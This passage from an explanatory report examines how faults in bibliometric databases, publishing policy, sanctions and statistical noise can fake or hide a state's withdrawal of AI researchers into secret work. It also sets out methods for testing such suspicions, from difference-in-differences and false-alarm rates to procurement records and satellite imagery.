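The correction assumes that the unlabeled papers come from the same mix of countries as the others, but they may not. In 2023, they made up a fifth of all papers but received only 7.5 percent of citations, so they are not typical. There were also about 100,000 of them in 2024, enough for large changes to go unnoticed. Even among the labeled papers, a real loss of 2,000 Chinese ones would have lowered China's corrected share by only 0.9 points, and Europe's share moved by about that much for no known reason. So although the correction addresses what looked like a withdrawal of 10,000 papers in the raw figures, a real withdrawal of 2,000 could still go undetected.

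Press coverage added to the confusion. On April 19, 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave 23.2 percent as a finding of the new edition. A reader who used that figure as a baseline and later looked up the 2024 share would see a steep fall that seemed to have happened since April. The article also gave China's share of AI patents as 69.7 percent, which is the 2023 figure; the 2024 figure was 74.2 percent.

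### Universities that seemed to give way to the state

The same two editions seem to contain even better evidence of redirected work. Each figure below is a share of the AI papers whose authors' institutions are known.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers from government institutions | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| Chinese papers from universities | 84.5% | 54.7% |
| European papers from universities | 79.5% | 55.3% |
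| American papers from universities | 75.6% | 50.9% |

The figures in the first two rows are much more likely to reflect a change in how OpenAlex or Stanford HAI sorts institutions into sectors than a move of thousands of Chinese academics into state institutes, although Stanford HAI does not identify such a change. A move could explain the Chinese figures, but universities in Europe and the United States lost about 25 points in the same year, and nobody has suggested that governments took over academic AI research there too. The 25 percent figure is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether Chinese state institutes have since published less.

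A real shift of a few points toward government institutes could have happened in 2024, but the jump is far too large for anyone to detect that shift.

### Records that arrive late

Indexing lag is the delay between a paper's publication and a complete record of it in the database. Stanford HAI stopped the publication counts in its 2025 edition at 2023 because capturing all of a year's papers can take until the middle of the next year.

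A modest indexing lag can make growth look like decline. Suppose a country's output grows by 10 percent, but the database has only 85 percent of the latest year's papers when an analyst counts them. The count will be 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of the previous year's, an apparent fall of 6.5 percent.

A database can list a paper before it records the paper's final venue. Conference papers made up 34.3 percent of AI publications for 2023 in one edition of the AI Index and 23.8 percent for 2024 in the next. The totals in each edition imply that the number of AI conference papers worldwide fell by about a quarter, from 83,000 to 62,000, even though total attendance at the 16 major conferences that Stanford HAI tracks rose in 2024. Stanford HAI points out that many papers appear on arXiv before a conference or journal publishes them, so the database may not have had their final venues yet.

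A shortfall caused by lag would look like the change of venue an analyst might expect from a restricted laboratory. Unlike a real shortfall, it shrinks as the records arrive. Until then, lag can also hide a real withdrawal, because analysts have learned to disregard low counts for recent years.

### New methods and closed sources

Machine learning accounted for 75.7 percent of AI papers in the AI Index for 2023 and 37 percent in the index for 2024, even though the number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 to 196,000. The first percentage is a share of papers. Because one paper can have several topic labels, the labels for the ten topics that Stanford HAI charts total about 529,000, and the second percentage matches a share of that total. Someone comparing the two editions could mistake this change of denominator for a sharp decline in machine learning research.

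Rankings of institutions also depend on the method. The Carnegie Endowment's talent tracker ranks Peking University first at NeurIPS 2025, but an analysis by AI World, cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), ranks Tsinghua University first. A newsletter that switched from one source to the other between years could report that the leading university had lost first place, even if neither university's output had changed.

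Trackers replace their classifiers too. Before its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI relied on outside providers that used different data sources and ways of classifying papers. CSET has changed the language model its AI classifier is built on, and it now uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, to label papers on large language models and chips from their abstracts. If a new classifier finds fewer papers, the drop looks like a withdrawal, and if it finds more, the increase can hide a real one. Even after a tracker relabels all the earlier years, a comparison with figures saved from an old edition will still contain the break. The new clusters CSET introduced in December 2025 caused the same kind of break in its map.

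Apparent trends can also result from the closure of a data source. According to ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus*, the documentation for CSET's corpus, OpenAlex is widely seen as the replacement for Microsoft Academic Graph, a free index that Microsoft shut down at the end of 2021. The documentation also still lists Papers with Code, a site that linked machine learning papers to their software, although Meta closed it in July 2025. Its closure should barely affect a count of papers, because most of the papers on the site are also on arXiv. But if an analyst relied on its software links to measure how many laboratories share their code, sharing would seem to stop in every country in the summer of 2025.

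### The 301 institutions that vanished

The largest false withdrawal with a known cause is also in OpenAlex. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted papers labeled as English from the ten most productive countries between 2000 and 2023. China's output in all fields rose to match that of the United States by 2011, then fell until 2016. None of the other nine countries showed a similar swing. In Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial databases, China's output grew steadily throughout.

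Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China and later corrected the mistake. They found 301 Chinese institutions with papers in 2011 and none in 2016, and checked the 50 with the most papers. All 50 were in China, so they rejected this explanation.

The second was that the database had lost journals, which was right. OpenAlex had 4,506 journals in 2011 that were missing in 2016, and these supplied about 41 percent of China's papers in 2011. Of those papers, 92 percent came from CNKI, the Chinese database that later restricted foreign access. CNKI supplied 60 to 70 percent of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011, 35 percent in 2014 and 1.6 percent in 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed the CNKI papers from every year, the rise and fall disappeared.

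Their percentages imply that China's recorded journal articles fell by a third, from about 548,000 in 2011 to roughly 360,000 in 2016, while its articles from sources other than CNKI rose by well over half.

Restricting the count to English-language papers did not prevent this, because OpenAlex detects a paper's language from its title and abstract, which Chinese journals often translate into English. In a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labeled as English, 99 percent were in Chinese.

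A system that raised an alarm whenever an institution stopped publishing would have raised 301 false alarms by 2016 because of one change in a database. The opposite error was possible in the years when large numbers of CNKI papers were being added, because a laboratory could have stopped writing for international journals while its country's total still rose sharply.

Since 2016, China's English-language output in OpenAlex has closely matched its output in the commercial databases, so this fault should not affect recent years. It may still distort long trends. Stanford HAI's series begins in 2013, in the middle of the decline. Stanford HAI says that China's share of AI papers has risen steadily since 2016, when the CNKI papers had almost gone, so part of that turning point may come from the database.

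### Papers without an address

Analysts looking for hidden work need to know which institution a paper came from, which is the detail most often missing. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of a 2022 release of OpenAlex, which found that over 60 percent of articles had no institution listed. The gaps were worst in the social sciences and humanities, but Chinese institutions were also noticeably underrepresented.

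Missing addresses can change a single laboratory's paper count more than real events do. If a laboratory publishes 80 papers a year and the database omits the address on 30 percent of them, its count falls to 56. A search by author name would usually find the other 24, but names can be missing too. OpenAlex recorded only the first author for 1,621 of the CNKI papers.

Two trackers can also treat the same missing address differently. Stanford HAI says that an author's country may come from the paper or from the author's most recent publications. CSET leaves the institution blank if none of its sources lists one. Suppose a drone researcher moves from a university to a military institute and stops naming an employer. Under Stanford HAI's method, her papers might still count for her country, which would hide the move. In CSET's corpus, they could drop out of the national total even though she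 was still publishing.

### Writing for Chinese journals

Changes in how researchers publish can be just as misleading, even in a perfect database. For decades, Chinese universities rewarded papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index (SCI), which are mostly in English. Many made such papers a condition for a doctorate or promotion, and some paid cash for them. Around 2020, ministries began discouraging the use of SCI papers to judge researchers, and Xi Jinping urged scientists to write their papers "on the soil of the motherland."

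How this policy might affect a tracker's counts depends on how much Chinese research was already published in Chinese. *The anglicization of science in China* (Li, Zheng and Ni) examined 2.2 million publications from projects that China's main science foundation approved between 2010 and 2015. Researchers had to report everything they published from these projects, so the data include journals that foreign databases miss. About 66 percent were in English and 34 percent in Chinese. If the policy moved a laboratory with this mix to an even split, its English-language output would fall by about a quarter, even if its research did not change.

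Li and colleagues found little overlap in content between the English and Chinese publications, so the missing papers would not simply be translations of ones the tracker already had. When an English and a Chinese paper were very similar, the Chinese one usually came out first.

Li and colleagues' data end too early to show whether the policy worked, but other figures suggest that it has not driven computer scientists out of international venues. The director of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher in the field, told The Wire China that authors in China accounted for 40 percent of its 40,000 articles in 2025, double the level of 2020. A Chinese AI group that now disappears from English-language journals is therefore departing from the trend in its field, and the policy explains its absence less well than it first appears to. The policy could still plausibly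 explain the absence of groups whose promotions depend on the new rules, and a laboratory with something to hide could use it as cover.

### Paper mills and AI-written papers

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell places on the author list, often to people who need publications for a promotion. Their output can hide a withdrawal by filling the gap that real researchers leave. When publishers catch a mill and databases drop its papers, the fall looks like a withdrawal. In the invented example of a government that moves a 60-author drone laboratory into restricted work, the country's papers on the subject fall from 200 in 2026 to 170 in 2029. If 30 of the 200 had come from a mill, a crackdown on it would produce the same fall even if the laboratory kept publishing openly.

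AI can now write much of a paper, which lets both honest and dishonest researchers publish more. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The field also gained many researchers over that period, so these totals do not show how much of the growth is due to AI. NeurIPS (2026) required authors in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, to write the papers substantially themselves and use AI only for copyediting and similar changes. The track's chairs called AI-written papers an "acute risk" to peer review.

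How much of the loss this growth hides depends on where it happens. In the drone example, the country's other laboratories publish 160 papers in 2029. If AI lets them write 25 percent more, they publish 200, and the national total is 210, higher than before the government moved the laboratory. If AI has raised output equally everywhere, comparing the country with the rest of the world still reveals the loss, because the country will be 37 percent below its expected total, almost the same as without AI. If only this country's researchers use AI so heavily, the shortfall appears to be only 21 percent.

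AI-written papers also make deliberate deception easier. A few people with a good model could keep publishing under a laboratory's name after its experiments had stopped, although experts who read the papers might notice.

### Sanctions, visas and the 2026 NeurIPS dispute

On March 23, 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook linking to a broad US government database of sanctioned organizations. The link implied that the conference would reject papers from Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and dozens of other Chinese organizations, and from people who worked with them. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that, two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers.

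The organizers apologized and changed the policy on March 27 (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026). They said they had meant to exclude only those on a narrower list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

By then, Chinese institutions had begun to respond. The China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies, announced in its *Statement* (2026), also dated March 27, that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and redirect the money to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also said it would no longer recognize NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. The Wire China reports that the association kept to this position after the apology. The penalty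 is narrower than a ban, since it covers only projects that the association funds, and the association still recognizes the papers' influence if Chinese societies evaluate them fairly.

A scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, fearing that a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. This is one person's impression, and official disapproval does not always keep authors away. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of IJCAI, another major AI conference, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to its 2026 meeting than anyone else, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

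If it did at NeurIPS, the effect on talent counts could be large. Suppose a quarter of the authors in China stayed away in 2026 and everyone else returned. In the Carnegie Endowment's figures, China's share would fall from 41 to 34 percent and the American share would rise from 34 to 38 percent. The United States would be back in the lead even if no researcher had changed jobs or kept a result secret. The missing authors might well present the same work at another conference, but a tracker that follows only NeurIPS would miss it.

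Washington often sanctions Chinese companies over suspected ties to the military or to state surveillance, so the original rule would have especially confused analysts by removing from the program some of the organizations they would most suspect of secret work. The boycott can also hide a real withdrawal, because a laboratory that joined a military project in the spring of 2026 and submitted nothing in May would look like many others that stayed away in protest.

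Sanctions can break up teams of co-authors even when a conference is open to everyone. Caixin Global notes that the US Treasury office in charge of sanctions said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, but writing a paper with a sanctioned party could count as a prohibited service. An American professor might therefore drop a joint project with a sanctioned company on a lawyer's advice, even if none of the work had become secret.

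Visa refusals have less effect on paper counts than on attendance. At IJCAI 2026, visa problems kept many Chinese authors away, but a paper can stay in the proceedings if a co-author presents it or the conference allows remote talks. An analyst tracking speakers or attendance lists would see a drop in Chinese participation that would not appear in paper counts.

Over several years, visa rules also change where people work, which tends to hide any withdrawal of Chinese researchers from open publishing. A computer scientist at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Researchers who stay in China publish from Chinese addresses and add to the country's total. The growing tendency to stay accounts for roughly half of China's gain at NeurIPS between 2022 and 2025. Even if the state had moved a sixth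 of the country's NeurIPS authors into secret work during those three years, China's share would still have risen.

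## How can a suspicious change be tested?

An analyst who finds a shortfall in a country's papers should first look for innocent explanations, starting with faults in the data, which are the easiest to check. If the shortfall remains, the analyst should compare it with changes in other countries and fields, and work out how often chance alone would produce it. Searching for evidence outside the literature is worthwhile only after these checks.

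A hypothetical country published 320 papers on underwater robots in 2022 and 340 in 2024, while the number published in the rest of the world grew by 25 percent. At that rate the country would have published 400 in 2024, so 60 papers seem to be missing.

### Checking the data

The analyst should repeat the count in a second database, preferably one that gets its records elsewhere. CSET's corpus and Stanford HAI's AI Index both draw on OpenAlex, so a gap that appears in both may come from a single fault in OpenAlex. Scopus or Web of Science would be a better check. For a handful of laboratories, it may be easier to read the conference programs and the laboratories' own publication lists.

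The count should also stop at the last complete year. In December 2026, that is 2024 by the Emerging Technology Observatory's rule of thumb for CSET's corpus. An analyst who can't wait for complete 2025 data could instead compare the number of 2025 papers on record at the end of 2026 with the number of 2024 papers on record at the end of 2025. This requires a copy of the data saved at the end of 2025, and it works only if the database is adding records as quickly as before.

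Finally, the analyst should apply one classifier and one list of sources to every year in a single release of the data. The change log for CSET's corpus records new data sources and new field classifiers in November 2023. In August 2025, CSET updated the sources again, along with the software that identifies institutions.

A fixed list of journals and conferences leaves out any that started later. If underwater roboticists moved to a new conference in 2023, their field would seem to shrink. Counting papers with both the fixed list and an updated one can reveal this. A shortfall that appears only with the fixed list is probably due to a change of venue.

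The apparent collapse in China's share of AI papers for 2024 would not have survived these checks.

### Comparing the change with changes elsewhere

Difference-in-differences is a method for separating the effect of one event from everything else that was going on. It compares the change in a group that the event affected with the change in a similar group that it did not:

estimated effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

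*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) gives a famous example from economics. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania in February and November. Anything that affected both states equally, such as a regional slump, would cancel out.

The method assumes parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines this as meaning that the average change would have been the same in both groups if the event had not happened. For the underwater robots, the analyst can make two comparisons.

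| Papers | 2022 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater robots, this country | 320 | 340 | 6.25% |
| Underwater robots, rest of the world | 1,600 | 2,000 | 25% |
| Other robotics, this country | 2,000 | 2,200 | 10% |
| Other robotics, rest of the world | 10,000 | 12,500 | 25% |

Subtracting raw counts doesn't work here. The country gained 20 papers on underwater robots and the rest of the world gained 400, so the estimated effect would be a loss of 380 papers, more than the country published. Because the groups differ so much in size, it makes more sense to assume that they would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) warns that the choice of scale matters in general, because trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. An analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results.

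The country's output on underwater robots grew from 320 papers to 340, a factor of 1.0625, while the world's grew by a factor of 1.25. If the country had kept pace, it would have published 400 papers, so it fell short by 60, or 15 percent. But its other robotics research also fell behind, with a ratio of 1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88. If underwater robots had lagged only that much, the country would have published 320 × 1.25 × 0.88 = 352 papers on them. The general slowdown in its robotics research therefore accounts for 48 of the 60 missing papers, and only 12 are specific to underwater robots.

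The second comparison could also hide a real loss. If a secret program had recruited from every branch of robotics, the other branches would have shrunk too, and dividing by their growth would cancel out most of the decline. An analyst who suspects a broad program should compare robotics with chemistry or medicine instead.

Data from earlier years can partly test the assumption of parallel trends. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) requires at least two periods before the event, and recommends measuring both how much the gap grows from one period to the next and how much it has grown since a fixed date. Suppose the country's output had been falling behind the world's by 8 percent a year for a decade. It would fall behind by 15 percent over two years, so the shortfall in 2024 would continue the earlier trend.

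Parallel trends before an event do not prove that the event caused a later divergence. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that the trends can diverge for some other reason. For example, a science ministry that cut its marine budget in 2023 would produce this pattern.

The analyst is also in a worse position than Card and Krueger, who knew which state had raised its minimum wage and when. An analyst looking for secrecy has to infer the event from the outcome, and can easily choose the starting year after seeing the data. It is tempting to start from an unusually good year, which makes almost any later year look poor. The comparison countries may also have secret programs. If China and the United States both moved their underwater roboticists into restricted work in 2023, neither would fall behind the other.

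### Illustration 1: 340 papers where 400 were expected

Now suppose the country's other robotics research had kept pace with the world, so 400 was the right expectation. Is 340 low enough to be suspicious?

The simplest model of a count is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so if 400 papers are expected, the standard deviation is √400 = 20. A count of 340 is then (400 − 340) ÷ 20 = 3 standard deviations low. Chance would produce a fall that large in fewer than one year in 700.

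But papers do not appear independently. One grant can lead to ten papers, a special issue can bring forward a year's work, and some conferences meet only every other year. If the true variance is nine times larger, at 3,600, the standard deviation is 60 and the same count is only one standard deviation low. A count at least that low occurs by chance in about one year in six.

A variance nine times the Poisson value requires only that the underlying rate of publication move up and down by about 14 percent from year to year, in addition to the Poisson variation. There is also evidence that real output varies more than the Poisson model allows. In *Scaling Phenomena in the Growth Dynamics of Scientific Output*, Matia, Amaral and colleagues studied the publications of 247 countries between 1980 and 2001 and found that growth was steadier in countries that published more. If papers were independent,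 a country with 100 times as many of them would have growth rates ten times steadier, but under the pattern they found, its growth rates are only about four times steadier.

Their result implies that the variance of a count rises roughly as the mean to the power 1.4. Statisticians call a relationship of this kind Taylor's law:

variance = A × mean^b

The Poisson distribution is the case where A and b are both 1. Cohen and Huillet (2022), in *Taylor's Law for Some Infinitely Divisible Probability Distributions from Population Models*, work out which values of b several other distributions can produce, including the negative binomial, which often replaces the Poisson when counts are too variable. With b = 1.4 and A = 1, the variance at 400 papers would be about 11 times the Poisson value. A = 1 is a guess, and a pattern across whole countries may not hold for a single subject, but nine times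 the Poisson value is clearly plausible.

Measuring the variance is better than assuming it. The analyst can calculate the same shortfall for each of the past ten years and see how widely the results vary. A standard deviation estimated from only ten values is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

### Illustration 2: one alarm in a thousand

The analyst may not have started with underwater robots at all. A computer could scan every research cluster on CSET's map and raise an alarm wherever the count is surprisingly low. If chance sets off the alarm in one of every thousand of the map's nearly 92,000 clusters, then when nobody is hiding anything the scan will produce:

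92,000 × 0.001 = 92 false alarms

Suppose five of the clusters contained a hidden program, and the test could detect half of them. The analyst would have two or three true alarms and 92 false ones, so about 3 percent of the alarms would be correct.

Underestimating the variance produces far more false alarms. Under the Poisson model, a fall of 3.1 standard deviations triggers a one-in-a-thousand alarm. If the true variance is nine times larger, that fall is only about one true standard deviation, and chance will trigger the alarm in 15 percent of clusters, or about 14,000 false alarms across the scan.

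A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses smaller falls. To expect only one false alarm from the whole map, the analyst would have to flag only falls so large that chance produces them once in 92,000 tries. For the field with 400 expected papers and the larger variance, more than half of the papers would have to be missing to meet that threshold.

Choosing the clusters in advance is a better solution. An analyst who names 50 clusters with obvious military uses and tests only those should expect 0.05 false alarms at the original threshold. This works only if the analyst names them before the scan, because picking the 50 most suspicious clusters afterward would bring the false alarms back.

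These calculations account only for chance. A database fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once, usually in one country and one year, and no threshold protects against that. A batch of alarms is a reason to recheck the data.

### Illustration 3: from an alarm to a probability

Even a fall that chance can't explain may have an ordinary cause, such as a lost grant or a change of fashion. The analyst needs to know how much more common such falls are in fields with hidden programs than in fields without them. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a probability:

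odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 percent of the fields an analyst watches contain a hidden program, and that the number of papers drops sharply in 50 percent of these fields and in 10 percent of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is then 5. Out of 1,000 fields, 10 have a hidden program, and 5 of those show a drop. 99 of the 990 ordinary fields also show a drop. The chance that a field with a drop contains a hidden program is therefore 5 ÷ 104, or about 5 percent.

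Then a second piece of evidence turns up, independent of the first and ten times more likely if there is a hidden program than if there isn't. The odds of a hidden program rise from 5:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 percent, so hidden work is still less likely than not even after two good pieces of evidence.

The starting figure of 1 percent is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it. The table gives the results for other starting points.

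| Probability at the start | After the drop | After the drop and the independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 85% |

Two analysts who agree on all the evidence could still disagree completely about the conclusion if they started with different probabilities. It would help if both stated their starting probability before they looked at the evidence.

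By the same calculation, steady publication is weak evidence against a hidden program. Half of hidden programs and 90 percent of ordinary fields show no drop, so the absence of one lowers the probability of a hidden program only from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI creates false positives in science, also treats evidence as a likelihood ratio. It explains that observations with a shared cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. By a standard formula, ten signals with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair provide as much evidence as about 1.8 independent signals, and adding more signals never raises that figure above two.

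This matters because a laboratory in trouble tends to show several signs together. Suppose the second piece of evidence is that the field has also lost its foreign co-authors, which might be ten times more common in hidden programs than in ordinary fields overall. Because the analyst already knows that papers have dropped, they should compare hidden programs only with ordinary fields where papers have dropped too. If 80 percent of hidden programs and 40 percent of those ordinary fields lose their foreign co-authors, the ratio is 2 and the probability reaches 9 percent, not the 34 percent that a ratio of 10 would give.

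### Would 300 missing people show?

An analyst who finds nothing also needs to know whether the test could have detected a change. A state that takes 300 people out of a field with 10,000 active authors, for example, removes 3 percent of them.

Ordinary variation differs by field. If the 10,000 authors write about 10,000 papers a year, and output varies less in larger fields, as Matia and colleagues found, the 15 percent standard deviation from the first illustration shrinks to about 6 percent. A 3 percent fall is half a standard deviation and would go unnoticed in almost any year. The state could take about 1,700 people before the fall reached three standard deviations.

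The loss would be easier to see if all 300 people came from one subject with 1,000 authors. They would be 30 percent of the total, compared with ordinary variation of about 11 percent. The number of papers might fall by less than 30 percent, however, because papers the missing people would have written with colleagues could still appear under the colleagues' names. A count of authors would therefore show the loss more clearly than a count of papers.

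An analyst can measure this sensitivity by taking the records from an old, complete period, deleting the names of 300 authors and any papers that have no other authors, and running the whole procedure to see whether it raises an alarm. Repeating this with several hundred different groups gives a detection rate, and running the procedure on the untouched records gives the rate of false alarms. These two rates could replace the invented 50 and 10 percent in the third illustration, at least for a state that withdraws people in the way the analyst simulated.

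### Looking outside the literature

Outside evidence is most useful when it arises independently of the missing papers. A news story that cites the analyst's own report adds nothing. Other links between the evidence and the first signal are less obvious. A laboratory that loses its civilian grant will publish less, and may bid for military contracts to pay its staff. The contracts would then seem to confirm the suspicion, even though the lost grant caused both changes.

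Searching too widely can also produce false confirmation. If an analyst checks 20 kinds of record about a suspicious laboratory, and each has a 5 percent chance of containing something that looks relevant even if the laboratory is innocent, the chance of finding at least one match is 64 percent. Even if every hidden program left such a match, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.6. For a fairer test, the analyst could mix the suspicious laboratories with similar ones that kept publishing, and give the list to a colleague who does not know which are which.

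**Procurement notices.** Some military purchases are public. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices name the winners, so they can be used to check directly whether a university or company has begun working for the military. Some of the winning research institutions had no well-documented ties to the defense sector.

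Military contracts are common, so finding one may be only weak evidence of a hidden program. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organizations with at least one. If 40 percent of laboratories in hidden programs had such a contract and 4 percent of similar open laboratories did, the likelihood ratio would be 10, as assumed above. At a university that has always served the defense industry, the figures might be 60 and 40 percent, and the ratio only 1.5.

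Procurement data need the same checks as papers. A set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing, so McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, although they report it as 16 percent. The notices also exclude classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well on public contracts can gain access to unadvertised ones, so a supplier that disappears from the notices may have lost the army's business or moved into more secret work.

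Requests for proposals, which armies publish before choosing a supplier, reveal more about what they want. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from the PLA. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. This confirms that the PLA wants such technology, but not that it recruited a particular drone laboratory that has stopped publishing. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

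The procurement requests are also evidence of how likely hidden programs are. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, commercial laboratories, not the government, appear to be building China's most capable models, and the PLA is adopting them. One request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. A military that can buy a good model has less need to take language researchers away from their universities, though it might still need people for problems that no company is working on.

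An analyst can use these documents to choose which clusters to watch, or to confirm an alarm later, but should not count the same document twice. If the analyst started watching drone research because of a request for drone software, the starting probability already includes that request.

**Job advertisements.** A university that stops publishing flight tests but advertises for flight-test engineers is probably still doing flight research. Fewer advertisements are weaker evidence, since a budget cut would reduce both hiring and papers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two included monitoring where researchers work, while six included satellite surveillance.

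**Computing facilities.** Satellites can photograph a data center whether or not its users publish anything. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia using seven detailed images and other sources. Epoch AI judged that one building was operating by May 2026 because it was structurally complete, its cooling fans seemed to be turning and cars were parked outside. A local government announcement helped date another building. The estimated capacity in August was equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

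This shows that Huawei has a large and growing data center, but not what runs inside it. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images, so other analysts may also struggle to repeat the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites, and suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centers.

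Satellite imagery is also limited in coverage. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had located the sites of only about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it was looking just for large facilities. Satellites would be most useful for finding a secret project to train a very large model, but the drone laboratory could do much of its work on a few machines in an ordinary building.

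A person who has worked on a project can say what it is for, which paper counts and overhead photographs cannot show. Scher ranks ways of finding covert AI projects by their costs and benefits, and puts whistleblowers first. Intelligence on known organizations comes second, including financial records that might reveal hiring or chip rental. Monitoring public research is only part of the third, a general search for unknown projects. An analyst who interviews people at a laboratory that has stopped publishing should ask the same questions at a few that still publish, because some of those will also have secrets.
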